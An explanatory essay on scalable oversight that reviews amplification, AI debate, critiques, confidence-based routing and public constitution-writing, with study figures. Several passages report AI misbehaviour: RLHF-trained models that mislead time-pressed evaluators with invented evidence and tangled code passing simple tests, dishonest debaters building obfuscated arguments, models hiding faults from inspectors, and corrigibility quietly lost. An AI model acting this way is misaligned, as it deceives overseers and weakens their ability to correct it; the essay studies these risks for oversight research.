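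In one case, judges mistakenly accepted a claim that the activists Ebert called "rich kids" and "slumming brats" in a review were high-school students. Details scattered through the review ruled this out, but no short quotation did. Under one version of the rules, nine false claims got through, and in eight of those cases judges failed to notice that evidence was missing. Ought thought that larger trees, better instructions and rebuttals in the experts' own words would help, but had not yet tried them.

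Defenders of the method have said that these experiments were never meant to refute it. They think solving very hard problems would take far larger trees, with software doing much of the splitting, so they would expect a few dozen people to fail. That is fair, but human experiments still provide little support for the central assumption.

### Language models in place of people

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on algorithmic tasks and reported that it learned complex behaviour efficiently without an external reward. These tasks have an exact structure, and software has had the most success on problems of that kind.

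EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, later had a language model break arithmetic expressions into simpler ones. As the expressions became more deeply nested, the model made more mistakes and produced more malformed output, such as unbalanced brackets. A single wrong step made the final answer wrong. These results date from the time of GPT-3, and current models are far better at arithmetic.

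More recent systems divide mathematical work differently. In 2025, Huang and Yang reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad with publicly available models. In each run, one model criticised a proof and another revised it, for about 20 rounds, and a single problem could take up to 100 runs. Thousands of short contributions can therefore produce a hard piece of reasoning. But unlike Ought's judges, the critic could look at the whole proof, and mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof correct.

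### Splitting a moral question

Multiplication splits cleanly into smaller tasks. To find 48 × 27, one person can work out 48 × 20 = 960, another 48 × 7 = 336, and a third can add the results to get 1,296. If each step is right, the final answer is too. Fact-checking also splits fairly well, since one person can look up a date while another looks up a name.

Separate people could each investigate part of the sub-agent question, such as how many sub-agents the system would create, what negative feedback does to them, and how much slower a method without that feedback would be. A hundred others could each test a moral principle against one particular case and report any conflict. An assistant could also look for the best objection, since opposing arguments influenced Corral and Rutchick's participants more than waiting did.

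But someone still has to weigh the reports, and their contents may interact. Perhaps the overseer wouldn't object to sub-agents that remember their past, or to intense negative feedback for sub-agents that immediately forget everything, but would object to combining them. If one person approves the memory and another approves the feedback, every step passes but the conclusion is wrong. The remedy is to ask about combinations as well, but 20 features make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and somebody has to notice which of them matter.

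Long reflection can also change the person who does it, and amplification may lose that change. After a month with the research on animal minds, the overseer might come to care about creatures she used to ignore. In the amplified version, someone instead reads for ten minutes and writes a summary, which the overseer reads with the same sympathies she had before. One of Ought's film reviews shows how meaning can be lost when reading is divided into small pieces. A paragraph about a decent woman's daily humiliations was clearly favourable to the film, although no single sentence in it conveyed much about the film's quality.

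Hubinger raises a related doubt about whether trees of people can reproduce flashes of insight. He adds that only the people who supply the training data need to be good at splitting problems. Training people to split moral questions well is harder than training them to split sums, because nobody has an answer key for moral questions.

Defenders reply that an early system doesn't need much moral philosophy, but does need to defer to people and handle uncertainty in a way they would endorse. In one discussion, a participant argued that the hard part of judging an outcome is often factual, such as whether people still understand and control their situation, and that factual questions are easier to divide into parts. Another thought an ordinary thoughtful person's moral reasoning would be good enough to avoid disaster, especially if the system later handed control back. This seems right for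 many decisions, but it doesn't settle the sub-agent case, where the system's ordinary work may already be doing the harm.

None of Ought's experiments included a moral question. The closest was whether a review supported a claim about a film's politics, and the judges disagreed widely even about that.

### Who decides what "at length" means

One critic objected that the agent has to learn or be told what it means for the overseer to consider an action at length. If it gets this wrong, it will estimate the outcome of the wrong kind of reflection, a problem similar to choosing a bad process of idealisation.

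Christiano answers by keeping the reflection short and ordinary. He thinks very long reflection in an artificial setting could change his priorities, and he trusts "a few hours of sitting at my desk under completely normal conditions" much more, because there is less time for a completely unexpected line of thought. Another defender added that the agent can learn from examples of a person's ratings and doesn't need a theory of the person. If it learns the ratings a little badly, it will probably perform a little worse without turning against her.

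Learning from examples works only if the examples come from slow thought. A developer can collect some of these, since 200 ratings at three hours each take 600 hours. The agent then has to predict the remaining ratings, and the algorithms in the 2018 study by Evans and colleagues did this rather poorly.

Christiano also worried that if the agent learns from ratings that people will supply later, someone other than the overseer might gain access and enter false ones. The agent could change its behaviour as soon as it expected false ratings, and in the worst case that change would itself give the intruder access.

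### Errors that pass from round to round

Amplification reuses the same overseer's habits at every level, so small errors can build up. Let *b* be the systematic error that she adds each time she combines her assistants' replies, and let *k* be the share of the assistants' error that she passes on. If *Bₙ* is the total systematic error after *n* rounds, then

*Bₙ* = *b* + *kBₙ₋₁*.

When *k* is below 1, the total error approaches *b*/(1 − *k*). If *b* is 0.5 points on a 10-point scale, the total settles at 1 point when the overseer passes on half of her assistants' error (*k* = 0.5) and at 5 points when she passes on nine-tenths (*k* = 0.9). If she passes on all of it, the total grows by half a point every round. Haste probably raises both *b* and *k*, because a hurried overseer makes more mistakes of her own and checks fewer of her assistants' replies.

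Ought's judges tended to believe what they read, and on average gave most of the false statements more than a 50 per cent chance of being true. If someone with that tendency did all 19,531 pieces of work in a tree, every piece would be subject to it.

Hubinger describes a safeguard in which a person, with the help of an earlier model, inspects each new model for deception or other dangerous behaviour before the next round begins. With that help, the inspector is at least as capable as anything the new model learned to imitate. But the new model may have become more capable than its examples by finding a more efficient way to produce them, and hiding a fault may be easier than finding one. An inspector who uses the same assistants is also unlikely to notice a moral mistake she shares with them.

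### Does a nearly right system improve?

Christiano has a more general reason for not expecting early mistakes to be fatal. A corrigible system is disposed to accept correction, which includes keeping people informed and leaving them in control. He argues that an agent that tries to satisfy its overseer's short-term preferences will become corrigible, because she wants an agent she can correct. If the agent is slightly wrong about her wishes, she would want it to find out, so it has a reason to help her fix the error. On this view, developers are aiming for a broad "basin of attraction", where a system that starts anywhere inside will tend to move towards the centre.

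One writer compared this to a space probe that people can reach only by radio. As long as the probe accepts new instructions, engineers can repair almost anything else, even the programming language it uses. But if they accidentally send software that ignores the radio, they lose the probe.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* accepts that engineers who can keep revising a system have the chance to improve its other properties. But it argues that, on the original conception of corrigibility, nothing similar pulls the system towards corrigibility itself. Another critic made the related point that a system aiming at human flourishing or some other broad goal may correct its own mistakes, but it will correct them towards the goal that training gave it, even if that goal is wrong.

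A third critic described how corrigibility could gradually be lost. Imagine a system that helps its overseer but has also come to care about somebody else. It decides always to help the overseer unless she someday tries to hurt that person. The exception may never apply, and the system behaves as before, but it is no longer corrigible. The critic admitted that this story was made up and treated the system like a person, but added that the argument for the basin seemed to rest on a similar story. Developers can't settle the matter by measurement, because they have no reliable test of why a system does what it does.

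In the probe comparison, the corrections come from engineers on the ground, who notice that something is wrong and have time to write new instructions. Overseers like the paid testers who accepted 86 per cent of the dangerous commands they saw would send very few corrections, no matter how open the system was to them.

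## Helping a hurried judge with debate and critiques

An overseer who misses most flaws may catch more if someone shows her where to look. AI models can do this by writing critiques, which list the flaws in another model's answer, or by debating the answer in front of her. She then checks a disputed point instead of the whole question.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two AI agents. Each agent answers the same question, and then they take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins. Training makes both agents better at winning.

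In one example of debate, a person asks two agents where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for a trip to Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge learns that the choice depends on whether the passport can arrive in time, without comparing beaches, weather or other destinations.

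The debate proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is true, an agent facing a capable opponent does best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether it holds in a particular setting.

### From a million records to one

Suppose an overseer wants to know how many of a million sub-agents received negative feedback above an agreed limit. One agent, Alice, says 12, and another, Bob, says she is wrong. Alice must then give a count for each half of the sub-agents' records, and Bob says which half is wrong. Every round halves the records in dispute, so after 20 rounds the two agents disagree about a single record, which the overseer reads. At a minute a round, the overseer needs about 20 minutes, while spending ten seconds on every record would take nearly 2,800 hours.

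Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers, and they relate it to the theory of computation. Let *H* be a judge who follows a quick checking procedure, where "quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. With perfect play, Alice wins if

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

Bob's opponent can win the debate if she has an opening statement *x*₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement *x*₂, and so on until the judge accepts her answer. A judge working alone can settle only problems in the complexity class P. A judge who is given a solution to check can settle those in NP. In a debate where the number of statements can grow with the size of the question, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, which includes perfect play in board games of limited length.

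The theorem assumes that the debaters play optimally and that the judge never misapplies her procedure. A hurried overseer will sometimes misapply it. Irving and colleagues offer the result only as an analogy.

Debate may not narrow moral questions in the same way, because no single record settles whether negative feedback harms a sub-agent. A debate follows one line of evidence, but many judgments combine several. Irving and colleagues suggest that one agent summarise all the evidence and the other attack any part of the summary. They expect this to work when the considerations simply add up, but are unsure about other cases. Debate is closely related to iterated amplification, except that an opponent rather than the overseer chooses which part of the problem to examine.

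Developers can train a reward model on the overseer's verdicts and let it judge most debates in her place, and the finished system can answer questions without debating. Her mistakes then spread in the same way as mistakes in hurried ratings.

Irving and colleagues' only formal experiment used images of handwritten digits. An AI judge that saw six random pixels named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing which pixels the judge saw, the honest program won 74.4 per cent of the time, or 88.9 per cent if the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance. The 88.9 per cent figure slightly overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge then had only two digits to choose between instead of ten.

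### Judges with a story and a stopwatch

The early experiments with people used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story to choose between two answers. Some saw only the story. Others also saw short quotations a writer had picked to support each answer, and a third group saw the quotations plus a written argument for each answer.

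The quotations made workers more accurate, but the arguments didn't. Extra time also seemed to make little difference. In pilot tests, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds produced almost the same accuracy, and workers who usually took longer were no more accurate than the rest.

The writers had argued for their own answers without responding to each other, which may be why the arguments failed. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added counter-arguments, raised the time limit to five minutes and used 16 judges who had done well in a pilot. The judges still did slightly worse with the arguments than without them, though the difference was not statistically significant. They also gave more wrong answers with the arguments (20.7 per cent) than without them (17.5 per cent). That gap disappeared when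 the payment scheme gave them a stronger reason to abstain if unsure.

### Judges who never saw the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) withheld the story from the judges, who read only the debaters' arguments and short quotations that software had confirmed were genuine. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. For comparison, the researchers also ran "consultancy" sessions, in which they used a single adviser and assigned that person the wrong answer half the time.

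In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as debaters and capped the whole transcript at 900 words.

| Experiment | What the judge could read | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | The story and quotations, for 5 minutes | 74.8% (no arguments) | 72.2% |
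| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Arguments and quotations | 74% (one adviser) | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Arguments and quotations | 80% (one adviser) | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Arguments and quotations | 60% (no help), 78% (one adviser) | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | Arguments and quotations | 48% (no help), 54% (one adviser) | 76% |

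At 240 words a minute, a judge can read a 900-word debate in less than four minutes, whereas a 5,000-word story takes about 21. In earlier work, people who had read the text answered 89 per cent of the hard questions correctly, about the same as Khan and colleagues' human judges. Readers would probably have done better on the questions in this experiment, though, because the researchers kept only those that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly.

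The results differ partly because the judges had different information. Parrish and colleagues' judges could search the story themselves, so they were already right three times in four, and reading arguments took time away from the text. The judges in the later experiments could rely only on the arguments. Their debaters could also answer each other over several rounds, and Michael and colleagues' judges could question the debaters. The pharmacist comparing two short answers would therefore gain less from a debate than an overseer facing 70,000 messages.

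The skill of the debaters mattered too. GPT-4 repeated quotations it had already used and was poor at defending a false answer, so the judge could easily tell when a single GPT-4 adviser was wrong. Skilled human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern with AI judges. When they selected more persuasive arguments, the judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate when there was only one adviser.

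Haste caused some of the remaining mistakes. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, the judge had stopped after one round or just after changing her mind, before the debaters could respond to her latest reasoning. Judges had an incentive to stop early because each extra round slightly lowered their score. In 38 per cent of the wrong verdicts, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater.

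### More flaws in the same time

A critique is simpler than a debate because the overseer reads one list of objections, with no replies. In experiments from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people looked for flaws in answers with or without critiques from an AI model. With the critiques, they found more flaws and rated the answers lower. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but they also found more major and critical ones.

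People took slightly longer with the AI critiques, because they had more flaws to write down. They edited only 15.3 per cent of the critiques they used. The rest may have been good enough to use unchanged, or people may not have examined them closely.

### Three minutes to catch a wrong answer

Training can also make the overseer's job harder. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could consult the story, had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program was correct, and they could test it.

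The researchers counted false approvals, which are wrong answers that an evaluator accepted.

| Task | What training rewarded | False approvals before | False approvals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about stories | A high score from a model of how people judge such arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about stories | A high score from a model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
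| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy. The readers used their full three minutes before and after the models were trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds compared with 540), so laziness doesn't explain the change. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests people tried.

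In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the explanation. They found that the reward models in the story task never received the story, and the model in training received only the beginning. In about 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the beginning didn't contain enough information to answer the question. A model can't learn to answer correctly without that information, so it learns to give answers that sound right. When they supplied the full story and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They reran only the version with general chatbot preferences, and did not repeat the tests with people.

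According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team regards the missing information as a realistic part of the design, since human raters often can't check a long text either. That fairly describes a hurried overseer, but the missing information makes the experiment weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would try to avoid such gaps. The criticism concerns how the models came to mislead people, so it doesn't undermine the finding that people who had three minutes and the full text accepted about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers.

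### Debate since 2025

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build an argument so complicated that its opponent, even knowing the conclusion is false, can only guess where the error lies. If one of the argument's 100 steps is wrong, a guess finds it 1 per cent of the time. The paper also cites a 2024 experiment by Rein in which language models debated code in front of people who couldn't program. The results were mostly negative.

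Debate can still help people when the subject is outside their expertise. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested judges on ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, and people who were unsure at the start gained most. The paper also reports a rise from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent on related subtopics, but with a *p*-value of 1.0 the data provide no evidence of a benefit there.

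The failure of the weaker AI judges matters because Irving and colleagues wanted a model to decide most debates to save the overseer's time. But Khan and colleagues' AI judges gained a great deal from debate, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit when the judge's verdicts serve as training rewards. The same paper cites Engels and colleagues' 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate succeeded most often at a given gap in ability, but all four methods succeeded less often as the overseen system got stronger.

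Some researchers now question whether the experts should be opponents. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that two AI experts who initially disagree work out the truth together while a weaker judge consults them. Neither expert is then assigned a false position. But if the experts agree on the same mistake, the judge has no opponent to point it out.

As of October 2026, there is fairly good evidence that debate helps people answer factual questions when they can't read the source or lack the expertise. The evidence on AI judges is mixed.

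### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Developers can also save an overseer's time by asking her about only some cases. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this with a fact-checking task in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence was more accurate than relying on either alone. The overseer has more time for each case she sees, as she does when agents ask only about irreversible actions, but she never sees the cases where the AI is confidently wrong.

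Jain and colleagues also found that the form of the help matters. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. Similarly, workers in Parrish and colleagues' study had done better with quotations, but adding arguments didn't improve their performance further.

The gains from combining ratings look smaller on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an improvement of 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. A perfect rule for choosing between the human and the AI would have added at most 8.9 points, because the human was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of items. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) explains that the approach requires people and AI to make different errors, and a way to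 exploit the difference.

### Success without an answer key

All of these experiments score the judge against known answers, but the sub-agent question has no known answer. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives the example of a debate over which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial, where a compelling lie might defeat the correct answer. Irving and colleagues thought a person could reasonably believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They wondered whether argument can move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. Michael and colleagues' judges had no strong opinions about the stories beforehand, so their success doesn't show whether it can.

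*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* summarises Irving and Askell's 2019 essay "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" as arguing that debate will usefully extend people's judgment only if they already have some minimum ability. Only experiments with people can show whether they do, and experiments on moral questions need a different way to score the judges' answers.

The reading tests suggest one, because their answer key consists of slow judgments. People with no time limit answered the questions, and researchers treated their answers as correct. For a question of value, the standard could be each person's own considered judgment. Let *fᵢ* be person *i*'s quick answer on a scale from 0 to 10, *dᵢ* the answer after a ten-minute debate, and *sᵢ* the answer after a month of study. The benefit of the debate is then

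(1/*n*) Σ [(*fᵢ* − *sᵢ*)² − (*dᵢ* − *sᵢ*)²],

which is positive if debate brings people closer to the view they eventually reach. An overseer who first says 7, then 4 after the debate and 3 after a month contributes 16 − 1 = 15.

This measure has a serious flaw. If the debate misled the judge and she never recovered, *d* and *s* would both be wrong in the same direction, and the debate would score well. To detect this, some people would have to spend the month reflecting without seeing a debate. Researchers could then compare the two groups' final answers, though only on average, because nobody can be in both groups.

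Other tests can reveal a failure without a known correct answer. Researchers can swap the debaters' sides, and if the verdict changes, it depended on who was arguing. Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge for her view after each statement. If every new statement still changes her mind near the end, the debate has not settled the question. They also suggest choosing a subject on which people are prone to a known bias and measuring whether longer debates reduce it. This third test is the most informative for moral questions, because a debate could pass the first two without reducing anyone's bias.

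A good debate may also end without an answer. Irving and colleagues propose that the judge reward an agent that admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission. On sub-agents, the most useful thing an overseer could learn in ten minutes may be that nobody knows yet and that it is better to wait.

### When help becomes persuasion

To advise a judge on a question of value, debaters need to know what she cares about, and the same knowledge helps them manipulate her. Michael and colleagues warn that a debater could get a judge to accept a framing that leads her to an answer against her own interests. For example, she might agree that the sub-agents are "a matter of efficiency" and from then on weigh only speed and cost.

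A hurried judge may also show belief bias, judging an argument by how well it matches what she already believes instead of by its logic. Irving and colleagues cite two studies in which time pressure affected this bias and one in which it didn't. They suggest using several judges, or training people to judge better.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, in which AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. This was true even when the experts chose their subjects, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

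An overseer who receives ten pages of reasons for approval can't check them in a minute, and the number of reasons may impress her more than their quality. Limits on length may therefore protect a judge. Khan and colleagues limited each argument in their debates to 150 words.

The judge's other protection is to have equally skilled debaters on both sides. Khan and colleagues rate debaters on the Elo scale. If their human judges' 88 per cent accuracy came from equally skilled debaters, arguing for the right answer gave an advantage of 400 × log₁₀(0.88/0.12), or about 346 points. A liar who was 346 points more skilled than the honest debater would win half the time. Using the same model on both sides removes that danger, but nobody has measured whether the better answer to a moral question has any advantage. If it has none, a judge hearing equally skilled debaters will give whichever verdict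 they were already inclined to give.

Two copies of one model may also overlook the same issue. If neither raises the possibility that software can suffer, the overseer will read a debate about the cost of the sub-agents and pick a winner without learning that her decision involved a moral question.

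## Doing the reflection before training

A debate can't help with a moral question that neither debater raises. Developers can look for such questions before training begins, when no agent is waiting for permission, and train the system on the answers people reach after thinking about them. The overseer only has to think each question through once, because the system can reuse the answer.

### A conversation about respect

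Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a chatbot that helps a person work out what she means by a value, then turns the conversation into a reward model for her alone. Their main example is a simulated farm on a six-by-six grid divided into four orchards. One blue agent and three grey agents each own an orchard. The blue agent earns a reward for picking apples but not for collecting garbage, and the user wants it to behave "respectfully".

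The program starts with more than 1,000 recorded runs of the simulation. It sorts them into clusters of similar behaviour and shows the user the most typical run from each cluster, so a few examples cover many kinds of behaviour. For each of these runs, she explains in one to three sentences whether the agent was respectful.

A language model then generates a guess about which features she is relying on and lists others she may not have considered. For example, the guess might be that she cares mainly about whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and the list might include whether the agent picks up garbage or steals apples. She replies to both. If they change her mind, she can explain the first runs again.

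Next, the program looks for a run that it can't classify confidently. If *p*₁ is the model's probability that she would call a run respectful and *p*₀ its probability that she would call it disrespectful, its uncertainty is

*U* = 1 − |*p*₁ − *p*₀|.

Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.02. The program asks her about the run with the highest uncertainty and adds her explanation to the record. In principle it repeats this until no run is very uncertain, but in the experiments it stopped after one round to save time.

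The finished reward model is a language model with the whole conversation in its prompt. It reads a text version of a new run and gives a reward of 1 if it predicts that the person would call the behaviour respectful, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary reward model learns only from a person's choices, but this one also has the person's reasons. For example, the pharmacist could tell it that she likes short answers only when they leave nothing important out.

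### Sixteen minutes of dialogue

Twenty-one people at the University of Waterloo used the program to define respect. Their conversations lasted 16 minutes on average, and the shortest took 7. In a second study, nine people spent an average of 18 minutes explaining how a self-driving car should choose between two groups of victims in an unavoidable crash. All the participants then labelled 50 more cases, and the researchers used 20 of these to test how well each method predicted a person's labels.

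| Method | Accuracy on respect | Accuracy on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without the reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on 30 labels from every participant | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect average the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful runs, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The network trained on everyone's labels did no better, because people meant different things by respect. One person looked only at whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others each considered seven features. Only two participants relied on the same set of features.

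People agreed more about the car, and the simple networks beat the dialogue in that case. But the networks needed 30 labels from each person, while the dialogue used six explained examples. The networks in the table also received each crash as a prepared list of features, and the personal networks scored only 67 per cent when given pictures instead. The dialogue therefore seems most useful when people disagree and each has time for only a few examples.

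The reflection changed some people's answers. Seven of the 21 participants in the first study went back to their original explanations, as did one of the nine in the second. In interviews, several said that the examples and the chatbot's suggestions had made them refine or widen their idea of respect. This fits the earlier finding that considering new arguments changes moral judgments more than extra time alone does.

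The reason the reflective version predicted people better is less clear. Participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue, but the comparison model had only the explanations they gave before reflecting. If the chatbot's suggestions changed someone's definition of respect, the comparison model would do worse simply because its information was out of date. It also lacked the example from the final round. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), the later version of the paper, reports the same accuracies but describes a comparison model whose examples came from both rounds. If that description is right, more of the improvement came from the reflective dialogue itself.

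The test labels were also fast judgments. Participants in the first study took less than 14 minutes to label 50 runs, or about 16 seconds each, although they had just spent 15 minutes thinking about the subject. Even the better model's predictions differed from their labels about a third of the time. The researchers didn't train an agent on any of these reward models. They cite earlier work in which trained agents were about as accurate as their reward models, but an agent that searches widely for high rewards might find and exploit its reward model's mistakes.

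### A thousand people voting on principles

A personal reward model could suit a household robot, but a chatbot with millions of users also needs some common standards. Constitutional AI is one way to set them. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model compares possible answers according to those principles. Its comparisons replace some of the human ratings in training.

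In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public to supply the principles. They recruited 1,002 American adults who had already heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Each had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and suggestions that a constitution could not implement, leaving 275 statements.

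To stop a large group from outvoting a smaller one, the software sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, A and B. It then scored each statement *s* by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement:

score(*s*) = P(agree | A, *s*) × P(agree | B, *s*).

Statements needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution. A statement with the support of 90 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B would score 0.72 and just miss. But the formula protects only minorities that the software has identified as a group. If a tenth of the people in each group strongly object to a statement and the rest support it, it still scores 0.81. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) similarly describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

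Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. One used the public's principles and the other used those Anthropic had written for Claude, which shared about half of the same ideas. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. The public's constitution put more weight on objectivity, and its model's behavior differed in ways that matched this. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. This suggests the model learned something from the principles, but the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

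Voting on about thirty separate sentences doesn't require much reflection. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that platforms like Polis may miss the reasoning behind people's views. Some of the statements people agreed on were nearly empty, such as "The AI should always do the right thing". People can easily agree with a statement like that without holding any view about what an AI should do. Ghafouri and colleagues extend their warning about such non-attitudes to Constitutional AI.

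### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman wanted something more specific than such statements. Their chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI should answer one of three difficult requests. In one request, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do.

If a participant replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked about a choice they had made and what they had paid attention to at the time. It summarised the answers on a "values card". For example, someone who began with "freedom" might end up with a card about helping the girl make her own choice without imposing any other agenda.

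Participants then read short stories, written by GPT-4, in which a person moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. Where most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting graph, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows.

They ranked the values with PageRank, a method designed for web pages, in which a value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values. Suppose some people think value A is wiser than B, and others think D is wiser than A. The support for A over B also counts in favour of D, which a simple vote would miss. On the abortion question, the value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion rose in the ranking as more people took part, although nobody had designated those women as experts.

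The median participant finished in 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89 per cent thought their own value had a fair position in the graph, and 70 per cent said they had learned something about other people's values.

But the stories themselves may have influenced participants. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that its biases could affect the answers. They could check this by showing other participants a story in which someone makes the opposite change. If most of them also said that this person had become wiser, the arrow would reflect GPT-4's storytelling.

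When participants chose from a list the values they thought wise to apply to their request, they picked 38.2 per cent of the values written for the same request and 38.3 per cent of those written for a different one. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations. It could also mean that the values are too general to distinguish advice about abortion from advice about a child's homework.

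### Agreement in fifteen minutes

In both of these methods, people contribute separately. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI mediator that helps a small group produce a joint statement. The mediator is named the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people will agree if they deliberate rationally under ideal conditions.

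Groups of about five people in the United Kingdom considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person had five minutes to write an opinion. The machine drafted many group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and used the predictions in a simulated election to choose the best drafts. Members ranked these drafts and criticised the winner, and the machine revised it. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

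Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Their own views also moved closer together, with the larger side's lead over the smaller on a question growing by about 8 percentage points on average. It did not grow in a comparison group whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. But participants reported no change of view in 60 per cent of the mediated discussions, and said they had moved towards the group in 30 per cent.

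The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met for an hour a week for three weeks. Support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, but views on Brexit didn't change.

These changes don't show that people reached better answers. The assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on a statement that rests on a shared mistake. Tessler and colleagues recommend using the machine only as part of a larger process. They trained it to write statements that people would endorse, but did not use those statements to train another system's values. A developer could do so by turning each statement into a principle for a constitution.

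### Constitutions as stored reflection

A written constitution preserves conclusions that people reached slowly. Its writers can spend weeks on a sentence that training then applies to millions of answers. The Anthropic constitution in Huang and colleagues' experiment drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so it also preserved reflection from before chatbots existed. Anthropic's newer constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, are later documents of the same general kind.

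People can read such a text, argue about it and correct a sentence, which they can't easily do with 10,000 hurried ratings. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* considers Constitutional AI simpler to understand than RLHF for this reason, and more open to democratic debate. Klingefjord and colleagues object that a constitution doesn't specify which principle takes priority in a particular case, and that it's hard to tell which principle led to a particular answer.

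Storing a conclusion also preserves any mistake or omission in it. Recording the reasons for it helps. Suppose the rule is that the system should not give negative feedback to sub-agents that have memories. That rule alone doesn't cover a sub-agent that forgets everything but passes its state on to a successor. If the rule is stored with the reason that memory might prolong distress, the system can work out that the successor may matter too.

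### Principles that conflict

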